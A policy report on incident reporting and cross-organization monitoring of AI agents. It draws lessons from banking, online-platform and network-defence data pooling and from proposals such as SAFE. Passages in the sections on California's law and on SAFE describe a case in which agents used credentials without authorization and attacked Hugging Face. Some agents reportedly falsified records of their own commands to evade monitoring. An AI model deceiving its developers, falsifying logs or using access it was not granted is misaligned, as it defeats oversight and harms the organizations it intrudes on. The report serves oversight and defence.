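The reports can be very brief. California's law, as published on Counsel Stack, requires the date, the reasons why the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The state can pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but the law doesn't require it to notify the affected organization. Reports are exempt from public records requests. From 2027, the state will publish anonymized, combined information once a year, which is too late and too general to help anyone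 match records from an attack in progress.

A government office could still connect cases that the companies involved see as unrelated. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form as CIRCIA Rule Awaits White* describes how the US cybersecurity agency added standard terms for attackers' methods to its voluntary reporting form to make reports easier to compare. If two companies reported the same unusual hostname, the agency could put them in touch.

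A proposed federal law, the FRONTIER Act, would displace the state incident-reporting rules in California, New York and Illinois, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a July 2026 post on the forum LessWrong.

### Why California's law didn't cover the Hugging Face attack

At a hearing on August 10, a California official said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a mandatory report. The state's emergency services office later told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

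*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines the definition of a reportable incident that California shares with New York and Illinois. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, such as an injury or more than $1 billion in damage, and the attack caused nothing on that scale.

The fourth category doesn't require harm, but an incident has to meet all of these conditions:

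- **The model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring.** Arnold and Llerena thought this was arguable in July, when little was public. The case became stronger in August, after Wijk and colleagues reported that some agents had falsified records of their own commands.
- **It happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.** OpenAI was testing whether its models could exploit software, not whether they would deceive OpenAI or attack a real company. This condition is probably met too.
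- **It demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk.** Arnold and Llerena considered this the hardest condition to meet. The financial harm was limited and nobody was injured, so the attack was a long way from the mass casualties or damage that the law has in mind.

Critics object that a developer may need a full investigation to learn whether an incident meets the conditions for mandatory reporting, although reporting is supposed to produce that information. They would base the duty to report on simpler facts, such as whether a safeguard failed or a model showed an unexpected dangerous ability.

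*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI governance research organization GovAI, cites the California decision as evidence of a wider gap in incident reporting. Although several jurisdictions already had reporting laws, the public learned of the recent incidents from AI companies, the victims, independent researchers and government evaluators. OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face incident, but GovAI points out that the EU rules don't require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share what they learn.

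GovAI recommends that reporting laws cover near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It also recommends more reliable ways to tell whose agent is responsible and rules on which records developers must keep. Both would help the receiving organization even if the developer's own report came late.

A lower reporting threshold alone wouldn't have led OpenAI to contact Hugging Face any sooner. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the credentials on July 20, the day it found them, and California's deadline would have been August 4. A duty to report near misses could have set an earlier deadline. OpenAI's responders found the agents' message board on June 27, so a 72-hour rule would have required a report by June 30. A 15-day rule would have allowed until July 12, when the attack was already under way. Even the earlier report would have helped only if the state had recognized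 the danger or OpenAI had stopped the test to write the report.

Broader reporting duties would take up more of companies' time and could send regulators more reports than they can read. Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic reports for less urgent incidents, with fast notice only for the most severe. They also warn that if a company's own risk assessments trigger the duty to report, this could encourage the company to do fewer assessments, unless the law sets a minimum. GovAI suggests trying legal protection for companies that report early and candidly.

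California may change its AI law. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI asked in August for stronger rules. On September 18, Governor Gavin Newsom gave an expert group two months to recommend improvements.

Rules for large developers would still miss many agents. Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that the computing power used to train a model is a poor guide to an agent's risk, which also depends on its tools, its autonomy and where it is deployed. The developer of an open-weight model usually can't observe what happens after a customer downloads it. If the manufacturer ran P-7 on such a model, only the manufacturer would have the transcript. Matias and Zhang would therefore extend reporting to the other companies involved in deployment.

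### Telling the organization that was harmed

According to an ABC News report summarized by ASPI (2026), an Australian policy institute, Australia's government wants AI companies to report rogue-agent incidents to the affected organization and to the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency. The affected organization would get the warning directly and could act on it. As of early October, the government hoped to introduce legislation before the end of the year.

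The rule could shorten any delay in reporting a case like the Medicare one, but it would need a definition of a rogue agent. P-7's use of an exposed password would be easy to classify, but the agent that cancels too many orders would be harder because its provider might see nothing wrong.

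## What have banks, online platforms and network defenders learned from pooling data?

Banks, online platforms and network defenders have all used pooled data to find activity that a single organization would have struggled to find. It is harder to say how well pooling works, because most of these schemes publish how many items their members shared or accounts they closed, and readers can't calculate detection or false-positive rates from those counts.

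| Scheme | What members share | Who can see it | Reported result | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Transaction Monitoring Netherlands** | Payments | A company owned by five Dutch banks | The banks wound it down in 2024 | EU law |
| **COSMIC** | Details of customers with several red flags | Six banks in Singapore and the central bank | Over 1,150 accounts closed in a year | One bank must already be suspicious |
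| **Section 314(b)** | Information about suspected customers | The US institutions in each exchange | Over 26,400 reports in fiscal 2023 | Few institutions use it |
| **Lantern** | Links, file hashes, keywords and account details | 31 companies | Action against about 31,500 accounts in 2025 | Old signals and patchy feedback |
| **GIFCT database** | Hashes of terrorist material | Member companies | 408,000 items in 2024 | Outsiders can't check the entries |
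| **DShield** | Firewall logs | Anyone can see the results | Early detection of the Lion worm | Finds only widespread activity |
| **Automated Indicator Sharing** | Technical indicators | US agencies and registered organizations | 10.3 million indicators in 2024 | One member supplies most of them |

### Banks: search everyone, or only suspects?

Project Aurora used synthetic payments, but banks have also pooled real records to look for money laundering. An estimated €16 billion is laundered in the Netherlands each year (AML Intelligence, 2023). In July 2020, ABN AMRO, ING, Rabobank, Triodos and de Volksbank founded Transaction Monitoring Netherlands (TMNL) to look for unusual payments between the banks. TMNL planned to begin with corporate clients (*Dutch Banks Forge Ahead with Joint Transaction Monitoring*, 2020).

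The banks expected an amendment to Dutch law to permit collective monitoring, according to Ropes & Gray's *Transaction Monitoring Netherlands* (2020). Meanwhile, the EU was preparing its own regulation. In February 2024 the newspaper Financieel Dagblad revealed that the joint approach didn't comply with it, according to Mondaq's *Joint approach to money laundering by Dutch banks under fire*. The banks decided to wind TMNL down that July, a decision that caused "widespread shock" among financial crime specialists, writes O'Donoghue (2024) in *Shock as Dutch banks' AML coalition, TMNL winds down operations*.

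The law forced TMNL to close, so the closure is little evidence of how well it detected launderers. Critics also objected to the role the banks had taken on, regardless of how well they detected laundering. In Privacy Web's *Dit betekent nieuwe Europese wet voor vooruitstrevende witwasaanpak Nederlandse banken*, a critic argues that the banks had moved from watching for laundering at their own institutions to policing it across the system, which is closer to the state's job. The EU's new rules still allow other kinds of partnership, according to Projective Group's *EU-Anti-Money Laundering Framework Alert* (2025).

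Singapore chose a narrower design. Its central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), launched the COSMIC platform in April 2024 with six large commercial banks. A bank may share a customer's details only if the customer shows several red flags and meets set thresholds, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Bill passed to establish platform for financial institutions to share information*. It can then ask another bank about the customer, volunteer a warning or add the customer to a shared watchlist. The platform initially covered three risks: misuse of companies, misuse of trade finance and the financing of weapons of mass destruction.

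In COSMIC's first year, banks closed more than 1,150 suspicious accounts and detected two suspicious networks (Sun, 2026, *S'pore tough on financial crime but some improvements needed*). The closures show that banks acted on what they learned, but they don't prove that the account owners were criminals. A source quoted by The Edge Singapore stresses that a bank shouldn't end a customer relationship solely because of COSMIC information, even if the customer is on the watchlist. MAS plans to add banks and widen COSMIC's scope within two years. According to Fintech News Singapore, MAS is weighing this expansion against customers' confidentiality and the risk that banks will drop legitimate customers.

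The red-flag rule protects most customers but limits what COSMIC can find. For instance, none of the faulty purchasing agent's nine sellers would have had a red flag to share. A search of everyone's records, as at TMNL, could in principle find that pattern, but it would mean examining far more innocent customers.

Singapore is now trying a broader search for scams. MAS is training AI models on transactions from five banks because a victim's money can pass through several institutions within minutes. According to The Business Times' *MAS partners banking industry to tap AI, machine learning*, the trial hashes account numbers, restricts the data to authorized staff in a monitored environment, and will delete everything at the end. Hashed account numbers may still be guessable, so the access limits may matter more than the hashing. MAS expects findings in 2027, according to CNA's *MAS flags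 major AI, quantum computing risks to financial institutions*.

In the United States, Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act lets financial institutions share information about possible money laundering or terrorism. Participation is voluntary and protects institutions from liability, according to the *Section 314(b) Fact Sheet* from the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). FinCEN's *314(b) Participation and Reporting* describes how even a request about a customer can lead the bank that receives it to investigate and file its own suspicious activity report.

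Use of the law is modest. In fiscal 2023, 7,790 institutions were registered to share, about 3% of the 294,000 organizations that file reports with FinCEN electronically, according to Money Laundering News' *FinCEN Releases Year in Review for FY 2023* (2024). Just over 1,300 institutions cited the exchanges in their reports, compared with 1,523 in calendar 2020, so use doesn't appear to have grown.

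A companion rule, Section 314(a), lets law enforcement send inquiries to about 14,000 institutions. In fiscal 2023, agencies named 4,606 subjects in their inquiries and received 55,400 responses, an average of 12 per subject. Banks can run these searches because they record who their customers are.

### Online platforms: matches without context

The Tech Coalition, an industry group, runs Lantern, an exchange for warnings about child sexual exploitation. A company that finds abuse on its own service can send the others a signal, such as a link, a file hash or an account name. The other companies must review the signal and may act only if they find a violation of their own rules.

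The Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025* describes how Meta shared signals and background from a case that police were investigating. Block, which runs the payment service Cash App, then identified 18 accounts connected to suspected sales or purchases of abuse material. Without Meta's information, Block would have found it hard to distinguish these payments from ordinary ones.

The overall figures are harder to interpret. The 2024 results below come from the Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024*:

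| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that shared signals | 8 | 15 |
| Companies that shared outcomes | 9 | 21 |
| Accounts acted against | 102,082 | 31,504 |
| Links acted against | 135,077 | 27,646 |
| Pieces of content acted against | 7,048 | 17,778 |

More companies took part in Lantern in 2025, but they reported action against 69% fewer accounts. The Tech Coalition cautions that reporting is voluntary and that companies change how they count, so the drop may not mean Lantern became less effective. But it also wants members to send more recent signals, because some signals are about activity that recipients have already dealt with.

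The total number of signals shared through Lantern is a poor measure of how much it helps with abuse that happens in conversation, because most of the signals are links and hashes. Members shared 983,602 signals in 2025, but only 6,941 (0.7%) contained account information. For grooming, in which an adult builds a child's trust in order to abuse them, account information made up 96% of the signals. Only five companies had connected their systems to Lantern automatically, while 22 used its web interface, which must make large batches difficult to check.

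BSR, a consultancy that assessed Lantern's effects on human rights, warns that signals lose context as they pass between companies. A mistaken signal could lead several platforms to shut out the same person. BSR adds that legal pressure could push companies to act automatically on every signal they receive, even though Lantern doesn't automate enforcement.

Appeals go to the companies that took action, so someone banned by three platforms might have to appeal to each one. Winning one appeal would not necessarily correct the shared record, because only the company that uploaded a signal can delete it, though other members can give feedback on its quality.

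Members deleted 44,210 signals in 2025. Some had reached the end of their retention period, and others may have been mistakes. The Tech Coalition keeps only each deleted signal's type and removal date, so it can't calculate from these records how often the signals were wrong.

The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) shares a database of hashes of terrorist and violent extremist material. Members can compare uploads with the database without receiving the original files. GIFCT (2025) reports that the database covered 408,000 distinct images, videos and texts in 2024. This figure does not measure how much harmful material members caught or how many legitimate posts they removed.

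A hash can't show why someone posted a file. The same video might be propaganda on one account and evidence of a war crime on another, so a reviewer has to look at the post. People outside the companies can't easily find posts that were misjudged if the database is closed to them, but publishing its contents could help people avoid detection. BSR discusses GIFCT's database when it weighs the same problem for Lantern, and suggests sharing some details with selected outsiders and other details with the public. According to BSR, Lantern bars governments from contributing directly, and members have 14 days to disclose any government request for access.

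GIFCT also has a procedure for sharing information during an attack, which it activated seven times in 2024 and 14 times in 2025, according to its *Our Impact in 2025* (2026). The increase reflects outside events as well as how GIFCT decides to respond, so it doesn't measure effectiveness either.

### Network defenders: one worm and ten million indicators

Johannes Ullrich, a security researcher, launched DShield in November 2000 to collect firewall logs from volunteers. These logs can record the time of each blocked connection, the address it came from and the port (the numbered channel) it tried to reach. The SANS Institute, a security training organization, built an incident database with DShield. On March 22, 2001, the database gave early warning of the Lion worm, which spread by itself between Linux servers. The warning helped limit the damage.

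A made-up worm shows why pooling helps. Suppose 1,000 infected machines each try 100 random internet addresses a second. With about 4.3 billion IPv4 addresses, each one receives:

1,000 × 100 × 86,400 seconds ÷ 4.3 billion ≈ 2 attempts a day

The owner of one address would probably ignore two blocked connections a day. If the owners of 10,000 such addresses pool their logs, the combined logs show about 20,000 attempts a day, all on the same port. Analysts can see this surge without knowing who owns the infected machines behind it.

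Pooling firewall logs works well against worms because a worm does the same thing to every target, and the logs need only a few standard fields. DShield would be much less useful against an intruder who targets one company, since nobody else's firewall would record the attempt.

The US government's Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) takes a different approach. Since 2016 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has let participants exchange indicators in real time, free of charge. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) traces the program's rise and decline:

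| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

The recovery in 2024 came mainly from one security company that joined in March. It supplied 89% of the collection open to all participants and 83% of the one for federal agencies. Without it, the total would have been at most about 2.3 million. The collapse in 2022 happened because one federal agency that had been sharing about 9 million indicators stopped.

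More indicators don't necessarily mean better protection. The program's busiest year in the table was 2020, but an earlier inspection of its work in 2019 and 2020 found that the information was not always good enough to identify and mitigate threats (Inside Cybersecurity, *DHS Inspector General cites unresolved problems in info-sharing system*, 2024).

The DHS Office of Inspector General blames inadequate outreach for the failure of Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) to attract more participants. Those it interviewed found AIS useful, but only 10 of the 135 it approached gave feedback, and satisfied users may have been more willing to reply. AIS costs about $1 million a month, or roughly $114,000 a year for each of the 105 participants in 2024. It is difficult to judge whether that is good value without a record of the attacks that participants stopped.

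### What agent monitoring can borrow

DShield's method should work for agent activity that repeats across many organizations, such as agents receiving the same malicious instructions from a compromised shared tool. Deployers could report the time, the tool's name and a hash of the instructions, and a sudden rise in reports would be visible even if nobody could identify the agents.

Lantern's experience supports sending a specific warning to an organization that can check it. Such a warning needs no shared identifier for the agent, and it would have suited the 14 Hugging Face tokens that an OpenAI agent posted in July. Lantern limits some sensitive signals, such as those about suspects who are minors, to the company directly involved. A similar rule for agents would keep an unproven accusation from reaching a deployer's other suppliers.

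A monitoring group should also record whether the recipient of each warning found a match, whether the activity was harmful, and whether the recipient had already stopped it. When a member withdraws a warning, the group should keep the reason, even if it deletes the personal data. The group could then estimate a false-positive rate, which isn't possible from Lantern's deletion figures or AIS's indicator counts.

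AIS depended on one contributor, and a similar dependence could be a particular problem for agent data because a few model providers hold a large share of the transcripts. A group could check for this by running its detector without each major provider's records in turn. If detection fell sharply without one provider's records, the group would know it was relying on that provider.

TMNL's closure shows the risk of building a system before its legal basis is secure. COSMIC bars banks from ending a customer relationship on shared information alone, and a similar rule would suit marketplaces.

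### Where the comparison breaks down

Banks can identify their customers far more reliably than marketplaces can identify their visitors' agents. A bank must verify a customer's identity, while agents often share an API key and a deployer can replace one in seconds. Matching records by deployer instead of by agent would be easier, but it would combine the faulty purchasing agent's record with those of the manufacturer's properly working agents. Singapore has used COSMIC for more than two years but is still examining common approaches to AI agents' identity and authority, according to The Straits Times' *S'pore unveils AI missions to fight financial crime, improve SME financing*.

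There is also much less agreement on what counts as misconduct by an AI agent. Laws define money laundering, and members of Lantern must label each signal with a category from an agreed list. Sellers could agree that an agent shouldn't use a stolen password, but they might disagree about how many cancelled orders make an agent faulty. Without a shared definition, an alert that one seller considers correct can be a false positive to another, so the group can't measure its detector's accuracy.

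Even an established scheme can lack a category its members need. Lantern's members were sharing signals about sadistic online exploitation before the Tech Coalition introduced a label for it in 2025, so the coalition couldn't track those earlier signals as a group. Agent behaviour is likely to require new categories more often, because models and tools change quickly.

Banks also have investigators and a legal duty to report suspicious activity, so they already have a process for handling a warning from another bank. Many deployers of AI agents have no equivalent team, so an alert about a purchasing agent might go to an engineer who can restart the software but doesn't know whether the orders were legitimate.

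A bank can still investigate a customer weeks after the first suspicious payment, but an AI agent may finish its task in minutes. Singapore's five-bank scam trial is therefore a closer comparison to agent monitoring than COSMIC is, because the banks in the trial need to recognize a pattern before the money moves on.

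## Why do organizations withhold data, and who could run shared monitoring?

Joint detection requires organizations to share their records, or at least to compute on them together, and many are reluctant to do either. Sharing takes staff time and legal review. It can also embarrass a company, expose it to a lawsuit or reveal a weakness to competitors, while most of the benefit goes to others.

### A sharing game

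Suppose nine sellers can send one another warnings about misbehaving agents. Sharing costs a seller $10,000 a year, and its warnings save each of the other eight $3,000 a year. The sender also saves $3,000 a year, because the others reply with what they know about the agent.

If all nine sellers share their data, each gains 9 × $3,000 − $10,000 = $17,000. But a seller that withholds while the other eight share gets 8 × $3,000 = $24,000 and pays nothing. If nobody else shares, a lone sharer loses $7,000. A seller therefore earns $7,000 more by withholding, whatever the others do, so if each considers only its own profit, all withhold and gain nothing.

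Three rules could change this:

| Rule | Others share: share / withhold | Others withhold: share / withhold | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | $17,000 / $24,000 | −$7,000 / $0 | Nobody shares |
| **Reciprocity** | $17,000 / $0 | −$7,000 / $0 | Everybody or nobody shares |
| **Liability protection** | $25,000 / $24,000 | $1,000 / $0 | Everybody shares |
| **Mandate** | $17,000 / $16,000 | −$7,000 / −$8,000 | Everybody shares |

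Under reciprocity, only sellers that share receive warnings. Sharing then pays once at least four sellers take part, since 4 × $3,000 exceeds $10,000, so four must be willing to start together. Reciprocity works less well on a large model provider, which may have the most useful records and the least to gain. If sharing cost the provider $50,000 and the sellers' warnings saved it $27,000, the threat of exclusion wouldn't be enough, and the sellers would also have to pay it at least $23,000.

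For liability protection, the table assumes that $8,000 of the cost is legal risk, such as a 2% chance of a lawsuit costing $400,000. Removing that risk leaves a cost of $2,000, less than the $3,000 a seller saves through its own warnings. If the seller saved only $1,000, protection wouldn't be enough.

Under the mandate, a regulator is assumed to catch one in ten sellers that withhold data and fine each one caught $80,000, so withholding has an expected cost of $8,000. A mandate can force sellers to report, but ensuring that their reports are useful is much harder. Reciprocity has the same weakness, because a seller could qualify by sending warnings that everyone already has.

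Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003) analysed this problem in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*. In their model, firms that share information spend less on their own security, yet they can reach the same level of security more cheaply. Without suitable incentives, however, each firm tries to free-ride on the others. Lower spending is also a risk for agent monitoring, because a seller that relies on its partners' warnings might cut back the monitoring that produces its own.

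People who run sharing schemes disagree about whether legal risk or a lack of useful information in return does more to discourage sharing. Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* describes a new US government council that lacks its predecessor's liability protections. Errol Weiss, Health-ISAC's chief security officer, thinks companies need such protections to discuss incidents candidly. The Internet Governance Project's *Defending Cyberspace* (2026) calls the antitrust obstacles a myth and blames government clearinghouses that give companies too little timely, useful information. Both could be right. In the game, a seller would share without legal protection if its own warnings saved it more than $10,000.

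In SC Media, the founders of the insurance company AIUC recommend anonymous reporting, another way to reduce the drawbacks of sharing data. It would spare a company some embarrassment, but it makes reciprocity harder to enforce because the group can't tell who has contributed. Recipients also can't ask an anonymous sender for a log entry they need.

### What companies disclose now

Manifold Security keeps a ledger of publicly reported incidents in which agents took harmful actions their operators didn't intend. According to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026), the ledger listed 59 incidents on October 30, dating from July 2025 to September 2026. The median time from an agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days. Companies fully explained the root cause in 24% of cases and gave the exact model and version in only 12% (about seven incidents).

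Manifold sells AI security products, so it benefits if disclosure looks inadequate. But its sample may make disclosure look better than it is, because it omits incidents that nobody made public. The 70 days include the time before the company noticed anything, and the company may have warned the victim privately much sooner.

Because the model versions are missing, another deployer can't tell whether it runs the same model, and detectors trained on one model can fail on another.

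Jack Nelson, chief information security officer at the software company Ivanti, told IT Brew that the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities was a decent, if imperfect, guide to what companies should disclose. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs is more doubtful. Muncaster (2026), in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, quotes his objection that when an agent uses access it shouldn't have, there is no patch to issue and no vulnerability to assign a number to. Krell expects reports of near misses to be the most valuable, but companies have the least reason to volunteer them because nobody outside knows that anything happened.

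### Where the main sharing schemes stand

#### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) is an industry group whose six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed an agreement to share information voluntarily. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three categories of information: vulnerabilities, such as ways around a model's safeguards; threats to the models; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm.

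Members have shared information under the agreement. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* mentions security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks (prompts that get around safeguards) and safety protocols. According to a Bloomberg report relayed in a blog post, *Frontier Model Forum*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google announced in April 2026 that they were sharing ways to detect Chinese companies copying their models. The game would predict this sharing, because copying hurts the companies that share the warnings.

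A faulty purchasing agent mostly hurts sellers, who aren't members of the Frontier Model Forum. Hugging Face wasn't a member either. The agreement's threat category covers attacks on models, so a harmful agent would be covered only if it revealed a vulnerability or a dangerous capability. The full agreement isn't public, and a comment on the forum LessWrong, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, points out that outsiders can't tell whether or how members would enforce it.

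#### The proposed US centre

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI information sharing and analysis centre (AI-ISAC). Similar centres already pass threat information between companies in sectors such as water and finance. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the plan gave the job to the White House cyber director's office, the Department of Homeland Security and the Commerce Department's AI standards centre.

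In February 2026, officials were still discussing the design of an AI information-sharing centre with industry and trying not to duplicate existing groups, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). Nick Andersen, the US cybersecurity agency official quoted in that article, couldn't give CyberScoop a timeline. IT-ISAC, the information technology sector's information-sharing centre, argues that the government should use existing bodies instead. IT-ISAC has an interest in that outcome because it is one of those bodies, but a new centre would have to build trust from nothing.

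#### SAFE

Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on July 27, 2026, six days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack. On August 4 the Alliance proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which would collect confidential reports about AI incidents, warn affected organizations and look for recurring failures. Hugging Face helped draft the proposal, along with Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike and Red Hat, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group*.

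Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) describes the draft rules. Members would report any AI system that accesses another organization's system without authorization, even if the agent believed it was in a simulation. They would also report some near misses and preserve evidence such as prompts, tool calls and credentials. The deadlines are:

- **As soon as possible:** notify affected organizations.
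- **Within four business days:** send SAFE a confidential first report.
- **Within 30 days:** publish a preliminary account, when appropriate.
- **Within 90 days:** report on repairs.

Cybersecurity Dive adds a 72-hour limit for telling customers about a credible data exposure.

If these rules had applied to OpenAI, and its discovery of the agents' message board on June 27 had counted as a near miss, the first report would have been due on July 2. That was nine days before the agents extracted anything from Hugging Face's servers.

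The Alliance has more than 100 members, but as of October they did not include Google, Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026). When asked about OpenAI, Nvidia's Mark Weatherford said that hundreds of companies were waiting to be vetted, but didn't say whether OpenAI was one of them. SAFE could still receive reports from deployers and victims, but without those four companies it would miss many of the transcripts that explain what happened.

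SAFE was also still a proposal in September, when the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* listed it as a request for comments. SAFE is modeled on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects confidential reports from pilots and others. US aviation regulators normally waive the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it to NASA within ten days. SAFE has no equivalent protection. An Nvidia executive told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that companies wanted to share, but a company risks much less by joining an alliance than by reporting an embarrassing incident to it.

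Governments have made looser proposals. On October 28, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, suggested a small international pilot that would begin with common incident categories, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*. On November 9, seven companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a text in Paris supporting better incident reporting. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French announcement gave no timetable or penalties.

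### Who should run shared monitoring?

Four kinds of organization could run it. An agent platform here means a company that runs the software in which other businesses' agents work.

| Operator | Coverage | Independence | Speed | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Model provider** | Its own customers' prompts and outputs | Low, since it would be judging its own models and customers | Seconds | Needs no new copy of the data |
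| **Agent platform** | Tool calls by all its agents, whichever models they use | Low, since the deployers pay it | Seconds | Needs no new copy, but sees many businesses |
| **Industry body** | Whatever members contribute | Depends on who funds and governs it | Minutes if automated, otherwise days | Needs new copies unless members use joint computation |
| **Government agency** | Potentially everyone, if the law compels them | Independent of companies, but not of political pressure | Usually days | Creates the greatest risk of use for other purposes |

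Platforms may have the best technical view of agent activity. Nvidia's Justin Boitano compared the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools, to an aircraft's flight recorder because it can monitor everything the agent does. But a platform can't follow what happens after a request reaches another company's system.

A government agency has legal power that the others lack, but it depends on companies for evidence. The US think tank CNAS (2026) makes this point about an attack that Anthropic detected through its own monitoring.

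Dividing the work is probably best. Providers and platforms can run detectors on records they already hold and stop agents quickly. An industry body can match their warnings without collecting the transcripts. A government agency can investigate serious cases and check that providers aren't ignoring alarms about profitable customers. Receiving organizations should have seats on the industry body's board, since they bear much of the harm when a warning comes late.

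### Getting an alarm to someone who can act

An alert does little good if it goes to the wrong recipient. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response* distinguishes incident reporting, which usually goes one way to an authority after the event, from incident response, which happens in real time among the affected parties. SAFE's four-day report is incident reporting. The Hugging Face intruders averaged about 160 actions an hour, so they could have taken more than 15,000 in four days.

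The right recipient depends on what has to stop:

| Who acts | What it can stop | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| **Model provider** | Calls to its model | The agent, if it can switch to another model |
| **Deployer** | The agent, and the credentials it was given | Use of credentials the agent took from others |
| **Receiving organization** | Access to its own service | Activity everywhere else |
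| **Cloud host** | The machine running the agent | Copies on other machines |

Standards for sending urgent security messages between organizations already exist. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework lets one organization's systems send signed messages, called security event tokens, to another's. Two companion standards define common events, such as the end of a login session or the compromise of a credential. If the purchasing agent P-7 logged in to a marketplace with a stolen password, the process might run like this:

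1. The marketplace blocks P-7's session and sends the manufacturer's sign-in service a signed message with P-7's credential number, the type of event and the time.
2. The sign-in service checks the signature, ends P-7's other sessions and stops issuing it new access tokens.
3. It sends a similar message to every other service that has accepted P-7's credential.
4. The manufacturer's on-call engineer gets an alert and stops the agent itself.

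This works only if the organizations have already connected their systems. The common events describe accounts, sessions and devices, so the members would also need to agree on new events for an agent that exceeds its spending limit.

Organizations without such a connection usually rely on email. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy*, for flaws in other organizations' software, lists security email addresses and private reports on the code-hosting site GitHub as preferred channels. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* describes a similar problem with AI models, where developers often have several inboxes and someone who finds a flaw affecting several developers has to report it to each one. An agent's credential could include an address for urgent alarms, which the deployer would have to staff at all hours.

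The SAFE draft suggests automatic stops when it is uncertain what an agent may do, according to THE Journal's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moving Under Linux Foundation* (2026). False alarms make permanent stops too risky. The monitoring group with 10 million daily sessions would flag about 10,000 harmless ones a day. Pausing each for ten minutes would take up roughly 1,700 hours of agent time a day, which is tolerable for agents that buy bearings but perhaps not for those that manage hospital supplies. A short automatic pause, followed by a person's decision, is a reasonable default when delay does little harm.

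### Would shared monitoring become surveillance?

A system that joined agents' records across organizations would also build up a history of each agent's user. Police, tax authorities or a hostile government could then demand access for purposes unrelated to harmful agents, and the people in the records might never find out.

The Internet Governance Project argues that the AI cybersecurity clearinghouse proposed in a 2026 US executive order would centralize power and expand state control over AI.

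Joining records reveals far more than each organization's separate file does, so it isn't enough for supporters to reply that model providers already hold users' conversations. Observers can also learn a lot, so SAFE's plan to admit governments only as "non-controlling observers" isn't a sufficient safeguard either. A court could also order a private body to hand over its records.

A better response to government demands for data is to store little that governments would want. Members can exchange specific warnings, use separate identifiers for different groups, and open full records only after an alert. They can delete unmatched warnings within days, and an outside auditor can publish how often governments asked for access. These limits would make some slow patterns harder to find, but that is acceptable because a permanent central store of transcripts would catch only a few more harmful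 agents while endangering far more people than that benefit justifies.

### Would it entrench large companies?

Large companies can shape a monitoring scheme to suit themselves. In September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a joint standards body that could begin work by early 2027, according to Prothom Alo's *গুগল, ওপেনএআই ও অ্যানথ্রপিকের যৌথ এআই নিরাপত্তা সংস্থা গঠনের উদ্যোগ* (2026), which relays a report from The Information. The body would mainly turn the companies' safety promises into testable standards. If marketplaces required compliance, smaller developers would have to follow rules written by their largest competitors.

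Even a neutral scheme can favour large companies. If connecting to it costs $200,000 a year, that is 0.02% of revenue for a company with $1 billion in sales, but 10% for one with $2 million. Requiring members to share warnings in order to receive them also hurts small companies, because one with only ten agents has few warnings to offer and could lose access to everyone else's.

The Linux Foundation, which took over the Alliance in September, says that no single vendor would control SAFE's findings, and the draft describes publishing detection rules and tests that anyone could use. Open publication would help small companies greatly, but it also weakens the incentive to contribute because companies that share nothing can still use the results. A group could publish its general lessons and reserve live warnings for members. Membership fees could rise with revenue, and a small company could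 earn its membership by promptly checking the warnings it receives.

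## What can be detected when some organizations do not take part?

A monitoring group will never include everyone. Large model providers may stay out (four had not joined the alliance behind SAFE as of October), and the owner of a small hobby site will probably never hear of the group. A group with missing members can still see part of most tasks, but it can rarely reconstruct a whole task.

### How much do the gaps matter?

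Suppose 70% of organizations take part, and a task passes through four organizations chosen independently:

chance that at least one takes part = 1 − 0.3⁴ ≈ 99%

chance that all four take part = 0.7⁴ ≈ 24%

One participant is enough to see part of the task, while one absentee is enough to prevent a full reconstruction. About two thirds of the time, the group has two or three of the four pieces:

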